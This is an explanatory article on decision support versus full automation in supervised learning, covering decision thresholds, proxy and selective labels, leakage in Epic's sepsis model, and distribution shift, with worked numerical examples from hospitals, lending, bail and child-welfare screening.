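# Decision support versus full automation in machine learning: which assumptions hold, and what they mean for safety

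## How does decision support differ from full automation?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning that fits a model to past cases with recorded answers to predict the answers for new ones. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will deteriorate, courts to estimate which defendants will miss a hearing, schools to find pupils who may drop out, and lenders to estimate who will repay.

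In full automation, the model's output triggers the action without a person judging the individual case first. For example, a card payment is declined because its fraud score is too high. In decision support, the model gives information or advice and a person decides. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which more than 60% of the US population lived in places where risk scores informed judges' pretrial decisions about defendants. Engineers tend to build and test models in much the same way for both uses, and whether that is reasonable depends on what the usual method assumes.

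### The standard set-up and its assumptions

A common example is a score for the risk that a discharged patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, built one at a branch of National Taiwan University Hospital using 19,890 discharges from 2017. For each discharge, they had five facts available on the day the patient left: age band, sex, length of stay, broad diagnosis group and destination (such as home or a care facility). They also had the *label*, the outcome to be predicted, which was whether the patient came back to the same hospital within 30 days. They fitted several models, chose a random forest (which averages the results of many decision trees), and ran it on 21,081 discharges from 2018.

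In symbols, each discharge is a pair (x, y), where x holds the five facts and y is 1 if the patient returned and 0 if not. The textbook assumption is that all pairs come independently from one fixed probability distribution P. A model f turns x into a prediction f(x), and a loss function ℓ puts a number on how far the prediction missed. Squared error, (f(x) − y)², is a common choice. What one would like to make small is the expected loss on a new case from P:

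E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Nobody knows P, so training picks the f that minimises the average loss over the n cases on record:

(1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

A flexible model can push this average close to zero by memorising the records, so the developers also run it on cases they held back from training. If those cases are also independent draws from P, their average loss is a fair estimate of the expected loss. Hardt and Recht (2021) remark in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that the whole procedure requires, in a sense, more of the same from the model.

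The Taiwanese model passed this test respectably. Its average squared error on the 2018 discharges was 0.119, where a forecaster who gave every patient the overall return rate of 20.7% would have scored about 0.164. Given one patient who returned and one who did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the right one about 82% of the time. (Testing on a later year is also sterner than the textbook requires, since a random sample held back from 2017 would have resembled the training cases more closely.)

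The procedure rests on four assumptions:

- There are enough labelled cases to learn from.
- The labels mean what they say.
- Conditions in use resemble those in training.
- The output is the decision, or converts into it without further thought.

The last is easy to overlook because the formulas only compare a prediction with an answer and contain no symbol for an action.

All four assumptions were doubtful in the Taiwanese hospital's project, which was fairly ordinary. Twenty thousand cases were probably enough for most patients. But among patients leaving for a care facility, the model ranked the right patient in a pair higher only 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, perhaps because there were few such patients or because five facts provide too little information about them.

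The labels were also a problem. An earlier analysis had put the readmission rate at 9.7%, but during revision the team found that the field they had used covered only days 15 to 30 and omitted the first two weeks. The true figure was about 21%. Even the corrected label misses patients who went to a different hospital, and it counts 128 people who died within the month without returning as "not readmitted". It also includes planned returns. Patients whose original stay carried a "planned admission or discharge" code came back 74% of the time, and that code accounted for 62.5% of the weight the model put on its inputs. When Po and colleagues removed those stays and refitted the model, the 82% fell to 73%. A good part of the model's apparent skill probably came from recognising patients whose next visit was already scheduled.

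As for independence, the data had no patient identifiers, so a person with six stays counted as six unrelated people. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) describe a related problem with treating a patient's course as separate snapshots. Two patients, one declining and one recovering, can have the same readings at a given moment. The model must then give both the same prediction, though one is nearly ready to go home and the other will soon need intensive care. They also describe developers mistakenly making a test result available to the model from the time staff took the sample, although on the ward the result arrives only with the lab report. This makes training differ from use from the outset.

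The remaining assumption is about decisions. A patient with an 80% risk of returning may need a home visit, a change of medication, a place in a care facility, or nothing, if the return is for scheduled treatment. Po and colleagues state that a model can identify the patients most likely to return without showing which intervention, if any, would keep them at home. They want the score calculated and hidden from staff at first, and later used to prompt a nurse's assessment, but not to decide where a patient goes. Liu and colleagues would add the institution's decision to the default textbook problem, which now includes only what is known about a person and what happens afterwards.

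### Two definitions, and a dispute about how far apart they are

*Clinical considerations when applying machine learning to decision-support tasks versus automation* (Jamieson and Goldfarb, 2019) defines automation as a machine completing a task independently, and decision support as a machine providing information or assistance to whoever is responsible for completing the task. The editorial accompanied a small trial in which 42 older adults answered a 52-item health questionnaire administered by either a nurse or a robot. The robot completed about 93% of its interviews without help. The same work by the robot counts as automation if its record goes straight into the file, and as decision support if a nurse receives the record and then confirms it, adds to it or just approves it.

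They expect automation where three conditions hold: making the prediction takes a human time and effort, people can decide what to do with the prediction long before it is made, and the surrounding work hardly has to change. Their example is radiology. Having machines read scans would have meant reorganizing the radiologist's working day and shifting accountability, and in 2019 they did not expect that to happen soon. Machines had taken over transcription instead. Radiologists used to dictate reports for a human transcriptionist, but increasingly software turned the recording into text while the radiologist was still there to correct it. The example is slightly ambiguous because whether a system counts as automation depends on which task is considered. The transcriptionist's job is automated, while the radiologist, who still checks every line, has arguably received decision support.

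The readmission score meets these conditions only in part. Reviewing twenty thousand discharges a year by hand is laborious. A hospital could also decide in advance to call every patient above some risk, but it could hardly decide in advance who should move into a nursing home. Using the score to choose which patients a case manager sees first also changes the case manager's work.

Jamieson and Goldfarb write that decision support raises design problems that never arise in full automation. They therefore reject the idea that it is "automation lite", a model that is not yet good enough to run alone.

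One difference is that decision support must present its output in a form a doctor can use, while a machine that completes the task itself can pass on its output in any format. Doctors work amid constant interruption and, on the evidence the editorial cites, have a shaky grasp of basic medical statistics. A tool that requires extra data entry or returns numbers that are hard to interpret can make their job harder, even when the numbers are right. In breast screening, software that marks suspicious areas on the image helps the person reading it, but a list of the same pixels' coordinates would not.

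Decision support also raises the question of whether staff trust the tool. According to the editorial, doctors may not need an explanation of each prediction if controlled trials show that using the tool leads to better outcomes, since they already prescribe drugs whose biochemistry they could not describe in detail. Trust is harder to establish when a tool lacks such evidence or runs on data that the staff know to be poor. For example, the Taiwanese hospital already had a rule-based flag for high-risk patients, but in 2018 flagged patients returned 24.5% of the time, compared with 19.6% for everyone else. Nurses who have worked with a flag like that have some reason to be wary of the tool that replaces it.

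Decision support and automation also affect labour differently. Automation has a fairly clear effect on the person whose task disappears. Support might let the same staff see more patients, let nurses and pharmacists take over work that used to need a doctor, or free doctors from paperwork so they can spend longer talking to patients. These aims require different tools for different users, so the hospital has to choose among them before it builds anything.

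The editorial offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, but data on use are reasonably consistent with it. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites a review of clinical decision support in which practitioners used the system in an average of only 34.2% of the events where they could have. A support system's effectiveness depends partly on whether people take up its advice, a problem that an automated system does not have.

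The editorial seems to oversimplify by assuming that designers know which of the two they are building. Sokol and colleagues call "decision support" a misnomer for most medical tools that carry the label. Developers train the models to reproduce human conclusions, because that gives them something to measure, and the tools then present doctors with finished answers that compete with their judgement. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke likewise argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often accidentally automate a decision they meant to support, leaving the person as a passive supervisor.

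### The steps in between

Human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, has a way to describe these mixed cases. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

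For the readmission score, the hospital's computer might collect the five facts and compute the risk itself, making acquisition and analysis fully automatic. It could then handle selecting the decision in several ways: show only the risk, recommend a follow-up visit, book one once a nurse approves, book one unless a nurse objects by the end of the day, or book one and send the nurse a note. Only the last is plainly full automation. The version with a deadline for objections becomes automation whenever the ward is too busy for the nurse to read the list. Even where the nurse must approve, the approval may be nominal if people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice against other available evidence.

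In this scheme, decision support differs from full automation by degree. This is mostly compatible with the editorial, because Parasuraman and colleagues also hold that automation changes the human's activity as well as replacing parts of it, and can create new demands for coordination. A nurse who approves bookings has a different job from a nurse who decides on them, and needs different information on the screen. Moving along the scale of automation therefore does not steadily reduce the design problems.

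### Who weighs the costs

What the person contributes at the decision step can be made fairly exact. Suppose a model gives a patient probability p of returning, and the hospital can either act, say by assigning a case manager, or do nothing. Acting for a patient who would have been fine costs c_FP, the cost of a false alarm (a "false positive"). Doing nothing for a patient who returns costs c_FN, the cost of a miss (a "false negative"). Let correct decisions cost nothing for now. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) × c_FP, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × c_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

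(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 9, the threshold for acting is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. For a patient at 20% risk, the expected loss is 0.8 if the hospital acts and 1.8 if it does nothing, so it should act, even though the patient will most likely stay well. At 5% risk, the expected losses are 0.95 and 0.45, so it should not act.

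Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general form of this rule and noted that standard learning algorithms, which are designed to maximize correct answers, in effect use a threshold of 50%, which is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The rule also requires a *calibrated* model, whose probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about one in ten of the patients it scores at 10% will return.

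Any threshold therefore implies a relative weight for the two kinds of error, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Po and colleagues set provisional cut-offs so that fixed shares of patients would fall into each risk group, which is sensible for planning workload. If their 77% cut-off for the top group were used to weigh errors, it would imply that an unneeded review by a full clinical team is more than three times as bad as a missed return, and they warn against using the cut-offs that way. Liu and colleagues note that thresholds in practice often come from a budget, in which case the relative weight depends on how many case managers are available.

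Even correct decisions usually carry some harm. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) accounts for this in setting a threshold for a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It scores each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, 5 for needless surgery on a benign tumour, and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. Finding a cancer thus lowers the percentage by 95 − 15 = 80 points, and the threshold becomes 5 / (5 + 80), about 6%. At that threshold the model catches 98% of cancers and correctly clears 61% of benign tumours. A developer who maximised accuracy on the same data would set the threshold at 31%, where the model clears 85% of benign tumours but catches only 88% of cancers.

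The fuller version also matters for the readmission score. Suppose follow-up costs 1 per patient and prevents only one return in five, and a return still costs 9. Acting for a patient at risk p then saves 0.2 × 9 × p = 1.8p, which exceeds the cost of 1 only when p is above about 56%. The threshold has moved from 10% to 56% although the model hasn't changed, and no one could have learned this from the training data.

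Under full automation, someone has to weigh the possible outcomes and set a threshold before the first case arrives, and that threshold then applies to everyone. Under decision support, the model can provide a probability and leave the weighing to the people involved. Wynants and colleagues favour this wherever doctor and patient decide together. A patient who dreads cancer more than surgery might reasonably choose a threshold of 1%, and a couple with fertility problems can use an estimated chance of pregnancy with no threshold at all. They make an exception for emergencies, where there is no time to deliberate and fixed risk groups tied to fixed actions work better.

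A rule that weighs the outcomes in advance can still use different thresholds for different cases. Elkan gives the example of a bank screening card payments, with a gain of $20 for refusing a fraudulent payment, a loss of $20 for refusing an honest customer, a loss of the full amount for letting fraud through, and a gain of 2% on each honest sale. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment at about 4%. A computer can apply this formula to every transaction without human help, because everything that affects the cost is already in the record. The formula is a numerical version of the editorial's condition that the response be settled beforehand. The harm of sending a frail patient home, by contrast, depends on whether a daughter lives nearby and what the patient is willing to put up with, which hospital databases seldom record.

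Decision support doesn't always let users weigh false alarms against missed cases for each patient, either. A tool that shows an alert instead of a probability has a built-in threshold, and a nurse who sees no alert can't apply a different one. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes a compromise from a hospital programme called PREDICT. Its developers show the clinical team how many alerts each of several thresholds would produce, what share of those alerts would be correct and what share of cases they would catch, and the team chooses a threshold it finds acceptable. This lets the people who bear the workload make the trade-off, but they make it once for all patients.

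Meyer argues more broadly that people make choices throughout the process, from selecting the data to using the output. When a decision is automated, the judgement is made earlier and by different people, who will usually never meet the person affected. Automation also removes the last chance for someone to notice that one of the other assumptions has failed.

| Assumption | What it asks of decision support | What it asks of full automation |
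|---|---|---|
| Enough labelled cases | Enough for the advice to add to what the person already knows; the person may handle rare cases alone | Enough for every kind of case the system will act on, including rare ones |
| Labels mean what they say | The person must know where label and aim differ, for example that "readmitted" includes planned returns | The label must match the aim closely, since any gap passes straight into the action |
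| Use resembles training | Someone must be able to notice a change, and have information the model lacks | Monitoring must catch the change, and something must stop the system |
| The output is the decision | Need not hold; the person needs a calibrated risk in a usable form, and time to weigh it | Must hold; the designers must know the costs in advance and have evidence that the action helps |

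## What if the labels are few, wrong or missing?

Public agencies often use supervised learning to ration something, such as places on a job programme, tax audits or visits from a social worker. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap*, list five mismatches between the method and decisions of this kind. Their running example is an employment office that wants to predict which job seekers need support:

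- Distribution shift: the labour market changes, so a model fitted to old records grows less accurate.
- Label bias: the recorded outcome only stands in for what the office cares about.
- Past decisions: earlier support programmes changed the outcomes that are now on record.
- Competing objectives and constraints: the office wants efficiency and fairness within a budget, while the model predicts a single quantity.
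- Human decision-makers: caseworkers may ignore the prediction or lean on it too heavily.

Label bias and past decisions both make labels faulty. Scarcity is an earlier problem, because a project needs labels before anyone can check whether they are right.

### Few cases, and experts who disagree

A bank collects thousands of labels by waiting to see who repays, but a company deciding whether to enter a new market has no comparable source. *Autoencoders for Strategic Decision Support* (Verboven, Berrevoets and colleagues, 2020) points out that strategic decisions are often one-off, poorly defined and slow to show their effects. It also claims that labels for decision support are always expensive and almost always unavailable. This seems about right where only an expert's opinion could serve as the label, but it is too strong for loans or hospital readmissions, where the outcome is recorded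 anyway.

One remedy is to ask experts for the missing labels. Verboven and colleagues tried this with ten consultants, analysts and directors at a European human resources company. The experts marked employee records, which had five facts each, and employer records, which had eleven, as normal, unusual or undecided. All ten did not agree on any of the first twenty employer records. When a record appeared twice, the experts gave it the same label 71% of the time for employees but only 60% of the time for employers, even though they rated the employer task as easier.

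Inconsistency on this scale limits what any test can show. Suppose there are two possible labels and an expert errs at random with probability e. Two answers about the same record then match with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

and a match rate of 60% implies that e is about 28%. A flawless model tested against that expert's labels would appear to be right only 72% of the time. The study is small, with fourteen repeated records, and it deliberately included records on which three statistical methods disagreed, so ordinary cases would probably produce less disagreement. Averaging several experts should also cancel some of their errors, at several times the price.

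The general-purpose language models of 2025 and 2026 have eased part of this problem because they are already trained on enormous amounts of text. An agency that wants to sort complaint letters can describe the categories, add a few examples and get usable answers, where it would once have had to label thousands of letters. But to find out how often those answers are right on its own letters, it still needs letters whose correct category it already knows.

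Testing a model can require many labelled letters. If the model gets 180 of 200 test letters right, its true accuracy is probably within about four percentage points of 90%. But if only 5% of letters report an emergency, 200 random letters will contain about ten of them, and each one the model misses lowers its measured detection rate by about ten points. Finding 100 such letters means labelling about 2,000. Using a second model to label the test letters doesn't solve this, because the test would then measure only whether the two models agree.

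People can make up for scarce labels when they know things about a rare case that the records omit. Verboven and colleagues chose an autoencoder, which needs no labels and leaves the judgement to people. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to rebuild it, and the facts it rebuilds badly are the unusual ones. It might show a manager that a firm's staff turnover is far above that of similar firms, but the manager would decide whether this is a problem. When the experts went through the output together, they found a real error in the employee data and objected to none of the tool's assessments. Automation bias may partly explain this unanimity, since the same experts had failed to agree on any of twenty records beforehand.

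### Labels that record something else

Labels can be wrong even when they are plentiful. Developers who want to predict reoffending usually have to train on a proxy label, re-arrest, because nobody has a full record of crimes. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) note that arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates. A model that predicts re-arrest well may therefore still predict reoffending badly.

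Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied health care algorithms that used expected health spending as a proxy for health need. Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill white patients. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues report that the scores therefore significantly underestimated Black patients' need.

Better prediction doesn't solve this. Suppose two patients are equally ill and each needs $10,000 of care next year. One will receive all of it, but the other lives far from a clinic and will receive only $7,000 worth. A hospital offers extra help to everyone with predicted spending above $8,000. If the model's only input is how ill the patients are, it has to predict the same spending for both, $8,500, and both get help. If the developers add distance from the clinic, the model can predict spending perfectly, at $10,000 and $7,000, and the second patient no longer gets the extra help.

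The distance in this example is informative about the gap between spending and need. It is therefore an exception to the widely shared view, described in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, that developers should use all the data they have because uninformative data will do no harm. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues likewise hold that collecting more data cannot remove the bias, and that developers have to think about how the proxy relates to the real target.

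*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal diagram to relate the outcome people care about, Y*, to its proxy, Y. No database contains Y*. The diagram also includes X, the information the model has; Z, what only the human decision-maker knows; and D, the decision. Training fits a model that predicts Y from X. Using its predictions as a guide to Y* requires a separate assumption, that Y is a good measure of Y*. The usual test on held-back cases cannot check this assumption because those cases also contain only Y.

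The framework covers five sources of bias: measurement error, intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding. Measurement error, the gap between Y and Y*, can affect any task. The other four arise only when the decision influences the outcome, as it does in lending, bail and welfare.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend several indirect checks on a proxy. In a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, developers imagine that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what concerns would remain. They can also train a model on one proxy and see whether it predicts others. For example, staff on the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a model that predicts whether a child will later enter foster care. Coston and colleagues cite research in which the model's score also identified children at higher risk of hospital visits for injuries, which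 the researchers took as support for foster care as a proxy for harm. The finding is reassuring about serious physical harm, but less so about neglect that never leads to a hospital visit.

A person can correct a bad proxy's errors only for the people they see. A nurse who meets a patient living far from the clinic can recognise how ill they are and override the score. But if the score decides who gets an appointment, the nurse may never meet that patient, and under full automation nobody is in a position to notice the error.

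Changing the label is usually better. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe a study of US tax audits, which fall disproportionately on people with low incomes. Predicting how much income a taxpayer had misreported, instead of the probability of any misreporting, spread the audits much more fairly, even with no explicit fairness rule. They regard the choice of what to predict as a policy decision that developers should not make alone.

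### Outcomes that nobody observed

Labels are selective when earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan.

Suppose 1,000 people with identical records apply for a loan. The bank's loan officers accept 600 of them because of a good reference, which nobody enters into the computer, and 10% of the 600 default. The other 400 would have defaulted at a rate of 40%, but they never got a loan. A model trained on the accepted applicants gets 600 identical records with 60 defaults, so it predicts 10% for everyone. If the bank then lends to all 1,000, the default rate is

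(60 + 160) / 1,000 = 22%

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $15 and a default costs it $85. Lending is then profitable on average whenever the risk of default is below 15%. Relying on the model, the bank expects to earn $5,000 from the 1,000 loans, but it loses $7,000. The loan officers' decisions had been earning the bank $3,000.

A test on held-back cases would not have revealed the error, because those cases are also accepted applicants, and 10% is the correct default rate for them. More careful analysis of the same records wouldn't have helped either, because they don't show whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. The overall default rate would be 6% if all of them would have repaid and 46% if none would have.

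Guerdan and colleagues would call the reference a confounder, because it is connected with both the decision and the outcome. They add that information only the person has is a danger when it influenced which outcomes were recorded. In tasks where decisions don't affect outcomes, such as judging what a photograph shows, the same kind of information gives the person a chance to contribute.

Loan officers can correct this fault if they keep reading references and rejecting applicants who lack a good one. The 10% is then correct for everyone who gets a loan. The officers could still underestimate the risk if they lowered that figure because of a good reference, which it already reflects. A bank that wants to automate has to collect the missing labels first. It could lend to 40 of the 400 rejected applicants, chosen at random, and expect about 16 defaults and a loss of about $1,000. It would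 learn that the officers had been relying on something important.

Past decisions can also change the outcome, which Guerdan and colleagues call an intervention effect. For example, some job seekers might have a 60% risk of long-term unemployment without help and 30% with it. If the employment office has always helped them, its records will show a rate of 30%. A model trained on those records ranks them as fairly low risk, the office moves its support elsewhere, and their risk rises to 60%. A caseworker who knows the history can allow for this, but can't tell from the score that they need to.

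Experiments could settle such questions, but Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note that cost and ethics often rule them out in the public sector. Few courts, for example, would release defendants at random to see who misses a hearing. Researchers who study bail have instead used differences between judges. If a court assigns cases at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges release some whom the strict judges would have detained, so researchers can observe whether those defendants miss a hearing. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used these differences to compare models with judges.

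In a hypothetical example, two judges each receive 1,000 defendants. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 120 miss their hearing. The lenient judge releases 900. A model ranks those 900 by risk, and the researchers remove the 200 riskiest from the count, as though the court had jailed them. That leaves 700 people, the same number as the strict judge released, and the court knows whether each of them missed their hearing. If only 90 did, the lenient judge's decisions and the model's together did better than the strict judge's.

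This result is for the lenient judge and the model together. The judge had already jailed 100 people, perhaps because of something visible only in the courtroom, and a model working alone would have to decide those cases too. A result like this is therefore better evidence for giving judges a model than for replacing them with one.

Some studies that compare judges also need to assume that strict judges differ from lenient ones only in having a lower threshold. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives a counterexample with three judges who decide who is liable for negligence. The judge who finds the most people liable (59%) is also the most accurate and wrongly blames only 5% of the careful people, while the judge who finds the fewest liable (51%) wrongly blames 45% of them. A researcher who assumed that the first judge was only harsher would therefore compare the wrong people.

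Judges may also care about things other than the outcome a model predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues call the error of ignoring these omitted-payoff bias. *Judging facts, judging norms* makes a related distinction between factual predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and the normative judgements about bail and sentencing that courts base on them. Even a perfect record of reoffending would not settle how much risk justifies holding someone who has not been convicted.

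### Labels and inputs that contain the doctor's suspicion

Many hospitals use a model that is supposed to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because early treatment saves lives. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied a widely used model from Epic, which makes software for hospital records. The model scores each patient every 20 minutes. Their data covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis.

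They measured the same model's performance three times, each time counting fewer of its predictions. The strictest count included only predictions made before staff ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggested that they already suspected sepsis.

| Predictions counted | Chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
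|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 87% | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 47% | 20% | 5% |

On the strictest count, the model did no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a high score could simply reflect a doctor's decision to prescribe them. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information that reveals the label.

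Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Predicting earlier is also harder because the hospital has less data on the patient. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its figure also fell, from 60% to 51%. By that rough comparison, the harder task could account for more than half of the Epic model's final 15-point fall.

Epic has since released a second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the new version ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time at four US health systems. The range was 80% to 90% when they counted only predictions made before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis. This is an improvement, and it shows that the earlier result doesn't apply to sepsis models in general.

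However, these percentages depend heavily on what counts as a prediction. The usual method takes each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. Using it, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained 86% for the second version in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They obtained only 62% when they counted every score separately, which is closer to what a doctor sees when checking the screen at a given moment.

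The labels also depend on whether doctors suspected an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic trained the second version on a standard definition called Sepsis-3. In the form Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis went unnoticed and untreated is therefore labeled as not having it. Wong and colleagues also acknowledge that an alert may prompt the orders that later confirm it, although the rate of sepsis didn't rise at their sites after the new model was introduced.

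The timing of the label is also doubtful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model could flag sepsis several hours before the labeled onset and still alert these clinicians only after they would have started treatment.

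Doctors can partly protect themselves from this fault by ignoring alerts about patients they are already treating, though this takes some time and patience, but they can't recover the early warnings the model failed to give. Full automation would be worse. If a hospital let such a model order the antibiotics and stopped asking doctors to look for sepsis, it would also remove the doctors' orders that the model's accuracy partly depended on.

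### Using expert agreement as extra labels

If experts' decisions affect the data anyway, developers might as well use them deliberately. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning from experts where they agree and from recorded outcomes everywhere else. The paper tests this on 46,544 calls to the Allegheny County hotline from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its model. The call workers who decide which reports to investigate want to find any child at risk, but the model's label is entry into foster care, and many children at risk need some other kind of help.

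Only one worker handled each call, so the researchers could not measure agreement directly. They first trained a model to predict the workers' decisions. If it predicted with more than 95% confidence that workers would investigate a certain kind of call, or that they would not, this suggested that the workers treated such calls alike. The researchers then checked that the confidence didn't come from just one or two people, by calculating how much the prediction would move if each worker's past decisions counted slightly more. For the calls that passed both checks, the worker's decision became the label:

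label = the expert's decision, if experts agree on cases like this one; otherwise the recorded outcome

Agreement among workers can also help with selective labels. When workers consistently dismiss a certain kind of call, the data contain no outcomes for it, and their agreement is the only information available.

A model trained only on foster care labels tended to overlook cases in which social workers later confirmed the report or offered services to the family. A model trained only on the workers' decisions found more of those cases but was much worse at predicting foster care. The model with combined labels predicted foster care about as well as the first model and was considerably better at predicting confirmed reports and offers of services. The comparison covered only calls that workers had chosen to investigate, because the others had no outcomes.

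The benefit of combined labels depends on whether the experts are right when they agree. In simulations based on emergency department records, a model trained on outcome labels alone ranked patients correctly about 80% of the time, and combined labels raised this to 86%. When half the simulated experts turned away every woman, combined labels still did slightly better than outcome labels alone. But when all the experts did so, the model learned their bias and ranked patients correctly only 60% of the time.

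De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that records of past decisions don't show whether a shared belief is correct. Suppose a worker investigates a call that the model scored as low risk, and the child never enters foster care. The worker may have been overcautious, the child may have faced a danger that called for a different remedy, or the visit may have made the home safer. The record is the same in each case. If developers count every such disagreement as the worker's error, they assume that their label is right, though the records don't show whether it is.

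They therefore recommend the method only for decision support, where the worker still has information from the phone call that the model lacks. They also describe a version that uses deferral, in which the model gives no score for cases on which experts agree, so that staff don't mistake a score that reflects their own habits for independent confirmation. Judging whether those habits are sound requires knowledge of the field or outcomes that neither the model nor the call workers produced. Allegheny County recorded confirmed reports and services, which is rare, but even those reflect the judgement of the agency's own social workers.

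## What if conditions in use differ from the training data?

Even a model trained on plentiful, accurate labels can fail when a hospital uses it in a different place or year than the training data came from. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the training cases and the cases the model is used on. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, lists sources of this shift in medicine, including different patient demographics, changes over time, patients at a different stage of a disease, and a different scanner.

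### Three kinds of shift

With x for what the model knows about a case and y for the outcome, the data can change in three ways:

- **The inputs change:** P_use(x) ≠ P_train(x), while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a hospital opens a ward for the elderly, and its readmission model meets far more patients over 85.
- **The outcome rate changes:** P_use(y) ≠ P_train(y), while P(x | y) stays the same. In a bad winter more patients have flu, but flu looks the same as before.
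- **The link changes:** P_use(y | x) ≠ P_train(y | x). A hospital starts phoning every patient after discharge, so fewer patients with the same recorded facts come back.

When only the inputs change, the model is still right wherever it was right before, but its weak spots may matter more. The Taiwanese readmission model was barely better than chance for patients going to a care facility. It would be poor at ranking patients at a hospital that discharged mostly such patients, even if their illnesses were no different from those in Taiwan. The remedy is to collect more of the underrepresented cases or give them more weight in training. Staff can detect the change immediately because they don't need to wait for outcomes.

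A change in the outcome rate has a simple correction if the rest of the assumption holds. The odds of an outcome with probability p are p / (1 − p), and

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new overall rate / odds at the old overall rate)

Suppose a model was trained on data in which 7% of patients had sepsis, and it gives a patient a 20% risk. At a hospital where the rate is 2%, the corrected risk is about 6%. The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so patients' ranking stays the same. But a smaller share of alerts is correct when sepsis is rarer. If a model flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it, 31% of its alerts are correct when the sepsis rate is 7%, and 11% when the rate is 2%.

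A change in the link between inputs and outcomes is harder to deal with. The inputs can look exactly as they did before, so nothing seems wrong until new outcomes arrive. No general formula corrects for the change, so the developers have to learn the new relationship from new cases.

### The Epic sepsis model at other hospitals

Real cases often mix these changes. The first version of Epic's sepsis model is probably the best-known example of a model that did worse in outside tests than in its developer's own. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time, but the researchers measured 63%.

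The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Many correct alerts added little because the patient was already getting treatment. The model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time in just 183 stays, or about one in every 38 it flagged.

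The gap between 63% and Epic's figures doesn't measure how much the patients differed, because Epic and the University of Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, points to Epic's labels to explain the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and ignored scores from after a clinician had acted. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition of onset.

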